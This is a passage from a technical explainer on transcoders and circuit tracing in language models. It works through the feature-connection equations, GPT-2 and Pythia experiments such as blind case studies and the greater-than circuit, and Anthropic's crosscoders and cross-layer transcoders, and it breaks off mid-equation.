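The fellows' circuit method calculates one transcoder feature's contribution to a later feature by multiplying two numbers. The first is how strongly the earlier feature activates on the current prompt. The second depends only on the weights, so researchers can compute it without running the model.

### The equations

A transcoder takes in the vector x that enters an MLP layer and computes

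f = ReLU(Ex + c)

TC(x) = Df + b

As in an SAE, E and D are the encoder and decoder matrices, c and b are learned constants, and f holds the features' strengths. Row i of E is the encoder vector of feature i, written eᵢ, and column i of D is its decoder vector, dᵢ. The strength of feature i is therefore

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·x + cᵢ)

and the transcoder's output is the sum of all the decoder vectors, each multiplied by its feature's strength, plus b. The constant cᵢ sets a threshold. If it is −0.5, the feature stays off until eᵢ·x rises above 0.5.

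Training minimizes both the error in copying the MLP layer and the sum of the features' strengths. Researchers want few features to be active, but the number of active features changes in jumps and provides no useful gradient, so training minimizes the sum of their strengths instead. The fellows gave each transcoder 32 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions, or 24,576 for GPT-2 small. Training one that size took about half an hour on a single GPU.

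The loss for each transcoder involves only one layer. It does not reward sensible connections to the transcoders in other layers, so any that appear are a by-product.

### One feature's contribution to another

A feature in a later layer, with encoder vector e and constant c, has strength ReLU(e·x + c), where x is now the stream just before that later MLP layer. When the feature is active, its strength is simply e·x + c, and because c is constant, only the size of e·x needs explaining. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* explains it in three steps, at first ignoring the rescaling that comes before each layer.

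The stream x is a sum of earlier outputs, so e·x is the sum of the dot products of e with each output. An earlier MLP layer with input y therefore contributes exactly e·MLP(y) to e·x.

The second step replaces that MLP layer with its transcoder:

e·MLP(y) ≈ e·TC(y)

The third step writes out the transcoder's output feature by feature:

e·TC(y) = f₁(d₁·e) + f₂(d₂·e) + f₃(d₃·e) + … + b·e

The last term is the same for every prompt. The contribution of earlier feature i is therefore

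fᵢ × (dᵢ·e)

The strength fᵢ of feature i changes from prompt to prompt, but the input-independent connection, dᵢ·e, stays the same. This dot product is the amount by which e·x rises when fᵢ rises by one. Only the second step is an approximation.

A single matrix multiplication gives all the connections between two layers. Two of the fellows' GPT-2 transcoders have 24,576 features each, so there are about 604 million connections between them. On a given token, most of the earlier features are off and contribute nothing, so there are far fewer contributions than connections.

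Ge and colleagues arrived at the same formula and called the property "edge invariance". They interpreted it to mean that if the main contributor to a later feature is active again on another prompt, the later feature will probably be active again, unless features with negative connections to it have also become active.

### Why an ordinary MLP layer has no such connection

Suppose a researcher has SAE features on both sides of an MLP layer and no transcoder. The earlier feature has strength f and adds f times its direction d to the stream. The usual estimate of its contribution to the later feature is

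f × (g(x)·d)

where g(x) is the gradient that the fellows used in linearization. Since g(x) changes with the prompt, so does the second factor. A researcher could average it over many prompts, but the average would no longer show how much the earlier feature mattered on any particular one.

A transcoder has ReLUs too, and Ge and colleagues address why these are acceptable when the MLP's are not. Two SAE features on either side of an MLP layer have thousands of neurons between them, each with its own nonlinearity, while two transcoder features have only addition between them. The value fᵢ is the earlier feature's activation after its ReLU, and the later feature's ReLU acts after all the contributions have been added up.

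A neuron in layer 3 and a neuron in layer 5 also have a fixed connection, the dot product of the direction the first writes and the direction the second reads. This is a virtual weight from the 2021 framework. But if both neurons respond to several unrelated things, knowing the dot product explains little about how the model works. Transcoders therefore contribute more interpretable units, not the fixed connections themselves, and the method is only as good as those units are interpretable.

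### A worked example

Real streams have hundreds of dimensions, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Let the later feature have encoder vector (1, 2, 0.4) and constant −0.5. Earlier feature A has decoder vector (0.5, 0, 1) and earlier feature B has (0, −0.25, 0). The connections are

A: 0.5 × 1 + 0 × 2 + 1 × 0.4 = 0.9

B: 0 × 1 − 0.25 × 2 + 0 × 0.4 = −0.5

A pushes the later feature up and B pushes it down. If nothing else in the stream matters, three prompts might go as follows.

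| Strength of A | Strength of B | Contribution of A | Contribution of B | Total with the constant | Later feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.7 | −1.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | −1.0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.9 | −1.0 | −0.6 | 0 |

The connections are 0.9 and −0.5 in every row. On the third prompt, A is active and still adds 0.9 per unit, but the later feature is off. A needs a strength above about 1.67 to switch the later feature on when B is at 2, but only above about 0.56 when B is off.

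Linearizing the earlier neuron, which computes ReLU(s + t − 1), gave it a connection to the surname feature s of 1 on one prompt and 0 on another. If the same unit were a transcoder feature, its connection to s would be 1 on both prompts, and the threshold would explain why it is inactive on the second. For a single unit, this only changes how the computation is described. It becomes useful when one threshold that a researcher can check replaces thousands of changing slopes.

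### From features back to tokens

The de-embeddings from the fellows' January sprint come from the same calculation, with token vectors in place of decoder vectors. With a transcoder, researchers can compute them from the weights alone, without taking a gradient at a chosen prompt.

The highest-scoring tokens for the Polish-surname feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small include "owsky", "zyk", "kowski", "chenko" and "oglu". The fellows described these as endings of European surnames, primarily Polish ones, though "chenko" is typical of Ukrainian names and "oglu" of Turkish ones. The label "Polish surnames" is therefore shorthand for a slightly wider list.

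A de-embedding covers only the direct route from the token's own vector to the feature. In later layers, much of a feature's input comes through other features, so researchers have to work back in stages, finding the earlier features with the strongest connections and then looking at which tokens activate those. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) automated this with a procedure called WeightLens, which goes through a model from the first layer to the last. For each feature, it collects the tokens with exceptionally high de-embedding scores and adds the tokens that describe any earlier feature with an exceptionally strong connection. It then runs the model and keeps only the tokens that activate the feature.

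WeightLens found a description for 58.8% of the features in the fellows' GPT-2 transcoders, 32.7% in a set for Google's Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in a set for Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. Different groups trained the three sets, so the differences may reflect the transcoders as well as the models. Many of the remaining features depend on context, which a list of tokens cannot capture. Where WeightLens failed, descriptions based on the text that activates a feature were also poor, so some of these features may simply be hard to interpret.

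### Through an attention head

So far both features have been on the same token. Information from other tokens arrives through attention heads. A head's output on a token is a weighted sum over source tokens: it multiplies each source token's stream vector y by a fixed matrix W and by an attention weight a, which says how strongly the head attends to that token. The contribution of one source token to the later feature is therefore

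a × e·(Wy)

which is the same as a × (Wᵀe)·y. The vector Wᵀe is a direction in the stream at the source token, and researchers can treat it as an encoder vector one step further back. They can de-embed it to see which tokens would raise the later feature if the head attended to them. They can also take its dot product with a decoder vector, which gives the contribution of earlier feature i on the source token:

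fᵢ × a × (dᵢ·Wᵀe)

Only the last factor is fixed. To continue the example, suppose A has strength 3 on an earlier token and W leaves vectors unchanged, so the fixed factor is again 0.9. With an attention weight of 0.5, the contribution is 1.35 and the later feature reaches 0.85. With an attention weight of 0.1, the contribution is 0.27, which is below the threshold, so the later feature stays off.

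Ge and colleagues traced an example of this in GPT-2 small. An SAE feature in the second attention layer is active inside square brackets. A feature for "[" in the first MLP layer raises its strength, and a feature for "]" lowers it. On average, one head carried 83.8% of the contribution from "[". In the string "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4", the "[" feature's contribution was slightly over 100% of the in-bracket feature's strength at the first "1" and at the "2", but 314% at the "3", where one pair of brackets has closed and the "]" feature offsets much of what the "[" feature adds. The head also attends less to a "[" as the text goes on, so the contribution shrinks with distance although the fixed factor stays the same.

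The fellows take the attention weights from the actual run and hold them constant. Otherwise, an earlier feature could affect both what information an attention head moves and which position it moves it from, and the feature's contribution would no longer be a simple product.

### Building the graph

Once a researcher knows that earlier feature i contributed to the later one, the next thing to find out is what activated feature i. The fellows do this by replacing the direction e with

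(dᵢ·e) eᵢ

and repeating the calculation. The new direction is feature i's own encoder vector, scaled by its connection to the later feature. In the example, suppose that a still earlier feature C supplies 2 of A's 3 units of strength. Through A, it then contributes 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 to the later feature. For an attention head the new direction is aWᵀe. This is the same arithmetic that neural networks use in training to send error signals backwards.

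There are far too many paths to follow them all, so the fellows use a greedy search, which keeps only the best candidates at each step:

1. Run the model on a prompt, save its activations, and choose one feature on one token.
2. Compute the contribution of every earlier transcoder feature on that token, of every earlier attention head from each source token, and of the token's own vector. Keep the k largest.
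3. Extend each of these k paths one step further back in the same way. This gives up to k² longer paths, of which the search again keeps the k largest.
4. Repeat until the paths are as long as desired.
5. Merge the paths into one graph.
6. Add error nodes for whatever the graph leaves out.

With k set to 10, the search chooses from at most 100 longer paths at each step, however deep the model is. In the merging step, each node's value is the sum of its contributions along all the distinct paths that start from it. If a feature for semicolons adds 0.6 directly and 0.3 through another feature, its node gets 0.9. The fellows treat the links between nodes in the same way, which avoids double counting.

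With the error nodes included, the value of each node equals the sum of what flows into it. Part of an error node's value comes from paths that the search dropped, and a researcher can recover these with a larger k. Another part comes from the transcoder's failure to match the MLP layer, and changing the search can't fix that.

A greedy search can also miss important paths because it drops those that look weak early on, even if strong branches further back would have passed through them. The fellows recorded one case, a feature for the word "caught", in which the search did not capture everything the model was doing. The published algorithm also ranks paths by how much they add, so features that suppress another feature come last. In the example, it would keep A and drop B. This ranking helps explain why a feature fired, but it is less useful for explaining why a feature stayed off.

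### What "input-independent" does not cover

The fixed connection describes a contribution to the later feature's total before the threshold is applied. Whether the total crosses the threshold also depends on everything else that is active, as the third row of the table shows. So even with a connection of 0.9, the later feature can be off when A is on.

Normalisation complicates the separation further. In GPT-2 and most other transformers, a step called LayerNorm rescales the stream before each attention and MLP layer. The fellows trained their transcoders on vectors taken after this step, so a feature's encoder vector reads the rescaled stream, while its decoder vector writes to the stream before rescaling. To account for this, the fellows multiply each direction by a scaling constant, which they estimate by comparing the vector's length before and after LayerNorm. On a given token, the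 constant is the same for every contribution to a feature, so it does not change their order of importance. But it does not scale the feature's threshold, so it can change whether the feature is active. If LayerNorm halves the stream on the first prompt in the table, the later feature's total becomes 1.7 ÷ 2 − 0.5 = 0.35. If it divides the stream by four, the total is slightly below zero and the feature is off. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) applies the fellows' formula to models that process images, and likewise warns that it ignores LayerNorm's nonlinearity.

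Attention patterns are a larger gap, because holding them constant doesn't explain why a head attended where it did. Part of that explanation is also fixed. Ge and colleagues showed that the raw attention score between two tokens is a sum over pairs of features, one on each token, and that each pair has a fixed coefficient. They applied this to a sentence that contains "WebM" twice. At the second "Web", a head attends to the first "M" and helps the model predict another "M". It attends there mainly because a feature for "Web" on the current token matches a feature for "comes after Web" on the earlier one. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features, and the attention a token receives also depends on the scores of all the other tokens in the prompt. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations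 of this kind to Anthropic's graphs.

Many researchers now put normalisation and attention into the formula itself. Golimblevskaia and colleagues, who took this version from Ameisen and colleagues, write the contribution as

fᵢ × e·(Jdᵢ)

The matrix J describes how a change in the stream just after the earlier layer carries through to the later one, with attention weights and normalisation held at their values for the prompt. If only addition lay between the two layers, J would leave dᵢ unchanged and the formula would reduce to the fellows'. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the same form for a model that handles both images and text. In Anthropic's cross-layer version, a feature has a decoder vector for each layer it writes to, and the connection is the sum of their effects. The new formula describes a single prompt more completely, but J changes with the prompt, so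 the second factor now depends on the input.

The transcoder's error, the difference between MLP(y) and TC(y), also varies with the prompt. Researchers can add this error back in as an extra term. As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains, the resulting model behaves identically to the original, but only on the prompt that supplied the error terms.

Finally, a fixed connection can be large and still have no useful role. GPT-2 small's stream has only 768 dimensions, so 24,576 feature directions cannot all be perpendicular, and many pairs of features have a non-zero connection simply because their directions overlap. Anthropic's team calls these connections "interference weights" if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. To study them in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, the team trained a one-layer model without any normalisation,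 so that its fixed connections are exact, and replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder of 4,096 features plus an error term.

The researchers looked at how the model completes the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", whose last two tokens are "IN" and "E". The largest direct connection from "IN" to any output token favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this connection affects the prediction, it makes the prediction worse. Across the model, the researchers found both helpful and harmful connections of every size. Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect on the model's output raised its loss by only 0.01.

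The weights show how one feature would affect another if it were active, but to find out which connections had an effect, the researchers had to run the model on about 537 million tokens of text. WeightLens also checks its candidate tokens by running the model. In GPT-2 small, the fellows found that the strongest connections only partly matched those with the largest average contributions.

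## What the fellows' experiments on small models found

In 2024 the fellows trained transcoders on GPT-2 small, which has about 120 million parameters, and on two models from the open Pythia family, with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. All three language models were small even for the time. The fellows first checked whether transcoders were as accurate and as easy to interpret as SAEs. They then tried their circuit method, but only on GPT-2 small.

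### Accuracy and sparsity in a single layer

The fellows trained several transcoders and several SAEs, with different sparsity penalties. A heavier penalty makes a network less accurate, so comparing only one of each would be weak evidence of which kind is better. For each network, they measured L0, the average number of features active on a token, and the language model's loss when the network's output replaced that of the MLP layer. The better kind of network reaches a lower loss at the same L0.

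The fellows measured loss in nats, as the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Unmodified GPT-2 small had a loss of 3.59 on their text, which corresponds to a typical probability of e^−3.59, or about 2.8%.

In April the fellows made this comparison on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, the ninth of its twelve layers (the numbering starts at 0). They wanted a layer late enough to have fairly abstract features, but not so late that most features would just predict the next token. Transcoders did slightly better than SAEs. This surprised Dunefsky and the others, who had expected transcoders to do worse for the same reason as Ge's group.

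*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* added layer 15 of each Pythia model to the comparison and measured the loss on 3.2 million tokens of web text. Transcoders matched or beat SAEs on all three models, and their lead seemed to grow with model size.

The fellows had tuned the learning rate on transcoders, which may have given transcoders an advantage here too. They tried a range of penalties for each kind of network but lacked the computing power for a wider search, and they acknowledged that SAEs might have outperformed transcoders with other settings. So the results do not establish that transcoders are better than SAEs, though they are stronger evidence that transcoders are roughly as good.

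It is even less certain that the lead grows. The results for Pythia-410M come from eight trained networks in total, and those for Pythia-1.4B from six. The fellows gave no error bars, so it is hard to say how much retraining the networks would shift the curves.

The test is also not very sensitive. As a worst case, the fellows replaced the MLP layer's output with its average over the whole dataset, which removes everything the layer does in response to a particular input. Even this raised the loss by only about a tenth of a nat or less. A difference of 0.02 between two networks is therefore at least a sixth of what the layer contributes, even though it is small relative to a loss of 3.6. For GPT-2 small, the fellows suspected that the loss rose so little because of dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and may have led the model to develop backups.

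In the April test, the fellows used passages of 128 tokens, the same length as in training, and they expected worse results on longer passages. A low loss also shows only that a transcoder's output is a good substitute for the layer's output. The transcoder may compute that output differently than the layer does.

### Replacing every MLP layer at once

A circuit can pass through many layers, so the fellows also tested their twelve GPT-2 transcoders together. When they replaced all the MLP layers, the loss rose from 3.59 to 4.23, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token from 2.8% to about 1.5%. When they replaced all but the first and last, the loss was 4.06, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 1.7%.

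The first and last layers therefore account for 0.17 of the 0.64 increase, more than a quarter. The transcoders for these two layers also had larger reconstruction errors than the others. The fellows thought GPT-2 small might use its first MLP layer to extend the vectors that represent individual tokens. Such a layer would work somewhat like a lookup table with an entry for each of the model's roughly 50,000 tokens, which would be hard for a transcoder to copy using only a few features at a time. The last layer might do something similar for the output, but the fellows declined to offer a hypothesis about it.

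The fellows described the overall result as decent. It is hard to judge because they gave no matching figure for SAEs in all twelve layers, or for a model with all its MLP layers removed. The increase is several times the one caused by replacing layer 8's MLP output with its average. Some of it probably comes from accumulated error, since each transcoder after the first receives input that earlier transcoders have distorted.

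The circuit method avoids this build-up. It runs the original model and gives each transcoder the real input to its MLP layer, so one transcoder's error does not change what the next receives. But each transcoder's own error remains, and the fellows did not know what kinds of text or computation it affected most. If transcoders consistently failed on one kind of computation, circuits built from them would miss it. The fellows left this question for future work, along with whether transcoders and SAEs make the same mistakes.

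### Are the features interpretable?

In April the fellows looked at the first 30 "live" features (those active on more than one token in 10,000) in a layer-8 transcoder. For each feature, they read the passages that activated it most strongly and looked for a pattern.

- 20 features had a more complex pattern. Examples from the same transcoder included sporting awards and text in square brackets.
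- 5 always fired on a single token, whatever the context.
- 4 fired on different forms of one verb, such as "fight" and "fought".
- 1 had no pattern that the fellows could find.

Some features that fire on only one word still depend on context. One fires on "general" in "general manager" but not in "five-star general". Another fires on "with" in "filled with joy" but not in "I ate with him yesterday".

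The fellows knew they were rating transcoder features, and they had no SAE features to compare them with. For the paper, they shuffled together 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE, both for layer 15 of Pythia-410M. One person then rated each feature from the passages that activated it most, without knowing which network it came from.

| Rating | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
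| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Not interpretable | 1 | 4 |

The fellows concluded that the two kinds of feature were about equally interpretable. A difference of three features out of 50 could easily be chance, so it doesn't support a stronger claim. The rater was also one of the paper's authors. The shuffling should have kept any bias toward transcoders from affecting the ratings, but another person might have set a different standard for what counts as a pattern.

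The difference is larger when features that respond to a single token are excluded. Of the interpretable features, 16 from the SAE and 6 from the transcoder seemed to fire on a single token regardless of context. That leaves 35 interpretable transcoder features with some dependence on context, against 22 for the SAE, a bigger gap than chance would usually produce. These features are more informative in a circuit, because a researcher can already see which token is present by reading the prompt.

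This advantage may depend more on which SAE the fellows chose than on SAEs in general. They used an SAE trained on the MLP layer's input, because a transcoder's encoder vectors also read that input. Such an SAE has to reproduce everything in the input, including which token is present, while a transcoder only has to capture what helps it predict the layer's output. The loss comparison used SAEs trained on the layer's output, and the fellows did not run a blind rating of those, so the two tests compare transcoders with different kinds of SAE.

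Both the April survey and the blind test relied on the passages that activate a feature most. The fellows called this an imperfect but reasonable substitute for measuring interpretability directly. A feature's pattern can be clear when it activates strongly but looser when it activates weakly, as their best-known case study later showed.

### Guessing what a feature does without seeing the text

Researchers usually interpret a feature by reading the text that activates it. But a researcher who has already read the text may look only for circuits that fit it and ignore parts of a circuit that don't. The fellows therefore ran "blind case studies" on features from layer 8 of GPT-2 small. They tried to work out what a feature responds to from its circuit alone, and read the text only after settling on a guess.

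They followed three rules:

1. The researcher may not see the text of any prompt, and refers to prompts and tokens only by number.
2. The researcher may run the model on those prompts and look at features and circuits, as long as this doesn't directly reveal the text.
3. The researcher may use anything computed from the weights alone, including fixed connections and de-embeddings.

The fellows described feature 355 in the most detail. They chose prompt 5701 from a list of those that activated it most. In that prompt, the feature had a strength of 11.91 on token 37. Their search for the most important paths pointed to that token and several earlier ones, including 31, 35 and 36.

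The fellows first looked at token 37, where two layer-0 features contributed strongly. The de-embeddings of both consisted mainly of semicolons. A layer-6 feature also contributed. To interpret it, the fellows looked up the layer-0 features with the strongest fixed connections to it, and the top two were the same semicolon features. Token 37 was therefore almost certainly a semicolon.

The contributions from earlier tokens came through attention heads. At token 36, the path led back to a layer-0 feature whose top tokens were years such as 1971 and 1973. At token 31, it led to a feature for an opening bracket. At token 35, it led first to another layer-6 feature. That feature's two strongest connections from layer 0 came from the Polish-surname feature and a feature for English surnames such as "Hawkins" and "Johnston", so the fellows took it to be a general surname feature.

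They now had an opening bracket, a few unknown tokens, a surname, a year and a semicolon. They guessed that feature 355 fires on semicolons that separate references in academic citations. A second prompt gave a similar pattern, with a small contribution from a feature whose top tokens included "Retrieved", "Neuroscience" and "Springer", an academic publisher.

When the fellows then read the text, they found that the top passages did contain semicolons in citations, such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)" in prompt 5701. Their guess was slightly too narrow, because the feature also fires, less strongly, on semicolons inside other brackets. They thought they might have noticed this if they had also studied prompts with lower activations.

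The case shows that the method can combine clues from several tokens into a correct and fairly specific description. But the researchers had more access to the text than the rules suggest. Features in layer 0 often respond to just one token, so anyone who can see which of them are active can reconstruct part of the prompt. The researchers identified the bracket, the year and the semicolon this way.

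To deal with this, the fellows introduced "restricted" blind case studies, in which researchers may not look at which layer-0 features are active on a prompt. They may still use the fixed connections from layer 0 to later features. Under this rule, the fellows could not have followed token 36 directly to the year feature, but they could have interpreted the two layer-6 features from their connections.

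### How often the guesses were right

In the main text of *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, the fellows gave the number of case studies as nine in one place and eight in another, where they wrote that six were restricted. The appendix shows that they studied nine features, two under the ordinary rules and seven under the restricted ones.

| Feature | Rules | Guess | What the text showed | Fellows' verdict |
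|---|---|---|---|---|
| 355 | Ordinary | Semicolons in academic citations | As guessed | Success |
| 235 | Ordinary | Past-tense synonyms of "to catch" | Forms of "caught" | Mostly a success |
| 1447 | Restricted | The word "all" | As guessed | Success |
| 6569 | Restricted | Someone telling or saying something in an interview | As guessed | Success |
| 4911 | Restricted | "Though" or "although" at the start of a clause | As guessed | Success |
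| 6414 | Restricted | Largely uninterpretable, sometimes Cyrillic text | As guessed | Success |
| 2725 | Restricted | Not offering or providing something, perhaps in legal text | The same, in any kind of text | Mostly a success |
| 479 | Restricted | Phrases like "with a total estimated" | A certain kind of passage | Failure |
| 9030 | Restricted | "Biology" as a subject of study | Many subjects, such as chemistry and economics | Failure |

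The fellows counted five successes, two partial successes and two failures. Four of the successes came under the restricted rules. These four are stronger evidence for the circuit method than the citation case, because a researcher would be unlikely to arrive at "although at the start of a clause" by luck.

The fellows had already released the code for one of the failures, feature 479, in April, saying they did so for transparency. They called feature 479 a "local context" feature, one that depends on the kind of passage, in this case passages about economic statistics, and not on a particular phrase. The method may be poorly suited to such features. If many tokens each contribute a little, a search that keeps only the largest contributions will drop most of them.

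The other failure, feature 9030, was less clear-cut. The fellows guessed that it responds to one science, but it responds to many. They made the opposite mistake with feature 235, guessing many verbs when it responds to only one. They called the first guess a failure and the second mostly a success, though someone else might have judged them the other way round. Feature 6414 is an odd success because the fellows correctly predicted that they would not be able to make much sense of it.

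Nine features from one layer of one model are too few for a reliable success rate, and the fellows acknowledged that more systematic analysis would have strengthened their results. They also did not repeat the exercise with another method, such as their earlier linearization of MLP layers, so it is unclear how much of the success depended on transcoders. And a correct guess does not confirm every link in a circuit. To check that the year feature helps activate the citation feature, for example, a researcher could switch off the year feature in the model and see whether the citation feature becomes weaker.

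### The "greater-than" circuit

The fellows also applied transcoders to a behaviour that other researchers had already explained in terms of neurons. When GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", it favours two-digit numbers above 37. In 2023, Michael Hanna and co-authors showed that the MLP in layer 10, the second-to-last layer, is important for this behaviour, and they studied its neurons.

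The fellows began with a single prompt. Their search gave high scores to transcoder features in layer 10, which received their input from earlier features through one attention head in layer 9. This agreed with the earlier analysis.

They then ran all 100 prompts of this form, with start years from 1700 to 1799, and looked for the layer-10 features whose strength varied most with the start year. They traced these features back through the attention head to layer-0 features for two-digit numbers, both by following the contributions on the prompts and by looking only at the fixed connections. The fixed connections could have led to features for other tokens, since only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary are two-digit numbers.

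To see what the layer-10 features do, the fellows took the dot product of each feature's decoder vector with the output direction of every two-digit number. The product measures how much the feature directly raises or lowers that number's score as the next token. Each of the three features that varied most was most active on start years for which it raised the scores of later years and lowered those of earlier ones. So the layer may work roughly by using a small group of features that together cover the whole century, each of which responds to start years in a certain range and favours the years that follow.

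The fellows next tested whether a few features could replace many neurons. They ranked features and neurons by how much their activity varied over the 100 prompts, then kept either the top k features or the top k neurons and set the rest to zero. They scored the model with Hanna and co-authors' measure, which is the total probability of years after the start year minus that of the other years. A model that puts 85% on later years and 5% on the others scores 0.80.

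With fewer than 24 units, features did better than the same number of neurons. A handful of features recovered most of the original model's performance, and it took many more neurons to reach the same level. But when the fellows added the 24th feature, number 5315, the score dropped sharply. The drop disappeared when they left this feature out, though the transcoder still did not fully match the original model.

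Feature 5315 raises the scores of all two-digit years by about the same amount, and the fellows suggested that this might be why it does harm. This explanation seems incomplete, because a perfectly equal boost would leave the odds between any two years unchanged, so it would neither help the model choose a later year nor make it favour an earlier one.

The fellows found the harmful feature by looking at the results, so the better curve without it shows what is possible once a researcher knows which feature to remove. The comparison with neurons may also be somewhat unfair. Setting most transcoder features to zero changes nothing because they are already off on any given prompt, but GPT-2's neurons are rarely at exactly zero, so zeroing thousands of them also removes whatever constant amount they usually add. Replacing each neuron with its average value would have been fairer.

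The MLP in layer 10 also provides only part of the behaviour. All the scores in the comparison lie between about 0.6 and 0.9, even with this MLP removed, so other parts of the model can produce much of the preference for later years. The fellows' method always holds attention fixed, so they did not explain why the head in layer 9 attends to the start year.

The small set of features describes the layer more simply than a long list of neurons does, but a different transcoder may give a different description. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* later applied cross-layer transcoders to the same task and found relevant features, but some of them favoured large numbers regardless of the start year.

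### How well fixed connections predict actual contributions

A list of a feature's strongest fixed connections is most useful if those connections also matter on real text. To check whether they do, the fellows chose a later feature and ranked all the features in an earlier layer twice, once by fixed connection and once by average contribution to the later feature over a dataset. Then they counted how many features appeared near the top of both rankings.

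They did this for two cases that had come up in their work.

| Number of top features compared | From layer 0 to a feature in layer 5 | From layer 2 to a feature in layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 30% |
| 20 | 50% | 25% |
| 50 | 44% | 14% |

In the first case, 6 of the 10 features with the strongest connections were also among the 10 largest average contributors. In the second, the two lists shared only 3 of their top 10 features and 7 of their top 50. All of these overlaps are far above chance, since two random lists of 50 from a transcoder's 24,576 features would share about 0.2% of their entries.

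The fellows concluded that fixed connections are a decent guide to which features contribute most. That is reasonable for the first case but generous for the second, where only 7 of the 50 strongest connections are among the 50 that matter most on average. Two cases are too few to tell which result is more typical, and the fellows did not test whether agreement is generally weaker between later layers.

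The rankings differ because a fixed connection does not reflect how often or how strongly the earlier feature fires. Suppose one feature has a connection of 2 but is active on only one token in 10,000, and another has a connection of 0.2 and is active on one token in 100. If both have a strength of 5 when they fire, the first contributes 0.001 per token on average and the second contributes 0.01, ten times as much, although its connection is only a tenth as strong. A researcher interested in rare but important events may still want to look at the first feature.

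The same thing can happen on a single prompt. In their April post, the fellows showed the connections from layer 0 to a layer-6 feature, apparently the surname feature from the citation case. The Polish and English surname features stood out among the fixed connections, but on the example prompt, three other features contributed most. In the citation case, the fellows had relied on fixed connections to decide that this layer-6 feature stood for surnames. The label fitted the text they eventually read, but they could not have determined from the connections alone which features had activated it on that text.

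## How Anthropic extended transcoders across layers

The fellows trained a separate transcoder for each MLP layer, so one concept can appear as nearly identical features in successive layers. Anthropic's team designed the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) to merge these copies. Like an ordinary transcoder feature, each CLT feature reads from the residual stream at one layer, but it can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later layers.

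### Why copies of a feature build up

Layers add to the stream rather than overwrite it, so a feature that one layer writes should still be there many layers later. But the stream vector tends to get longer from layer to layer, and normalisation divides by its length. Ameisen and colleagues saw this growth in their 18-layer research model, and other researchers had found it in GPT-2 and Pythia. Suppose an early layer writes "Copenhagen" with strength 3 into a stream of length 30. If the stream has grown to length 120 and nothing has added to the "Copenhagen" direction, later layers read the feature at a quarter of its original size. The model has to write the feature again to keep it readable.

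When several layers write the same information, per-layer transcoders learn a separate copy of the feature for each layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which calls for "Denmark", Anthropic's per-layer transcoders gave a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features. A researcher has to inspect every link to find that little changes along the path. The path also stops at any layer whose transcoder has not learned its copy.

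In October 2024, Lindsey and colleagues had illustrated the problem with a hypothetical example. Two features are present over five consecutive layers, and the model combines them into a third, which is present in the last three. Separate SAEs for each layer would find 13 features (5 + 5 + 3), and many of the arrows between them would only show a feature causing itself one layer later. Ideally, there would be three features and two arrows.

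They also described cross-layer superposition, a different way for a feature to involve several layers. Since each layer adds its result to the same stream, two neighbouring layers can work almost in parallel, and a model might compute one feature partly in each. A transcoder for either layer alone would then capture only part of the computation. Chalnev had raised much the same objection to copying single MLP layers. In the January 2024 issue of *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic's team had said it expected to write about cross-layer superposition and had listed a toy model of it as an open problem, but the issue's note on transcoders did not link them to it.

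### Crosscoders

The October post introduced the crosscoder, a variant of the SAE that reads from several layers and writes to several layers. If x(ℓ) is the activation vector at layer ℓ, the basic version computes

f = ReLU(E(1)x(1) + E(2)x(2) + … + E(L)x(L) + c)

x̂(ℓ) = D(ℓ)f + b(ℓ)

Each crosscoder feature has a single strength on a given token, shared by all layers, but a separate decoder vector for each layer. A crosscoder can therefore treat two directions in different layers as one feature if they are active on the same text. An older method by Yun et al. treated them as one feature only if the direction stayed the same across layers.

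Lindsey and colleagues compared a crosscoder for the residual stream of an 18-layer model with 18 separate SAEs. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a clearly lower loss, so the layers must contain a good deal of duplicated structure. However, at large compute budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much training compute as the SAEs to reach the same loss. Most of its features were strongest in one layer and faded in the layers before and after, often gradually. Their directions were more stable from layer to layer than chance would predict but still drifted substantially, so a method that gave each feature one fixed direction would have missed much of this change.

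The basic crosscoder does not suit circuit tracing, because its features can read from a late layer and write to an earlier one, which the model cannot do. Anthropic's team therefore tried a "weakly causal" version, in which a feature reads one layer and reconstructs that layer and all later ones. This version needed three to four times as many features to perform as well as the basic one. In a "strictly causal" version, features read the residual stream at one layer and predict only the outputs of the MLPs at that layer and later ones. Lindsey and colleagues called this version a "cross-layer transcoder" and had run preliminary experiments with it.

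In another experiment, the team used a crosscoder that read the stream just before one MLP layer and reconstructed both that stream and the layer's output. Some of its features existed only in the output, which suggests that the layer had computed them. One of these was active on words for uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional", and its strongest inputs were features for particular words of this kind. The team found these inputs by multiplying each input feature's strength by its fixed connection to the output feature, as in the fellows' method.

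None of this dealt with attention. The team was considering three options: holding each prompt's attention pattern fixed, training weakly causal crosscoders on the attention outputs, or building interpretable substitutes for the attention layers. They used the term "replacement model" for a model that would combine such substitutes with strictly causal crosscoders. By March 2025 they had settled on holding attention fixed, and they now used the term for a model in which only the MLP layers had changed. This model did not use the sparse attention block from the January 2024 note.

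### The cross-layer transcoder

A CLT has one group of features for each MLP layer. Let x(ℓ) be the stream that enters MLP layer ℓ and y(ℓ) the layer's real output. Ameisen and colleagues compute the feature strengths and the reconstructed output as

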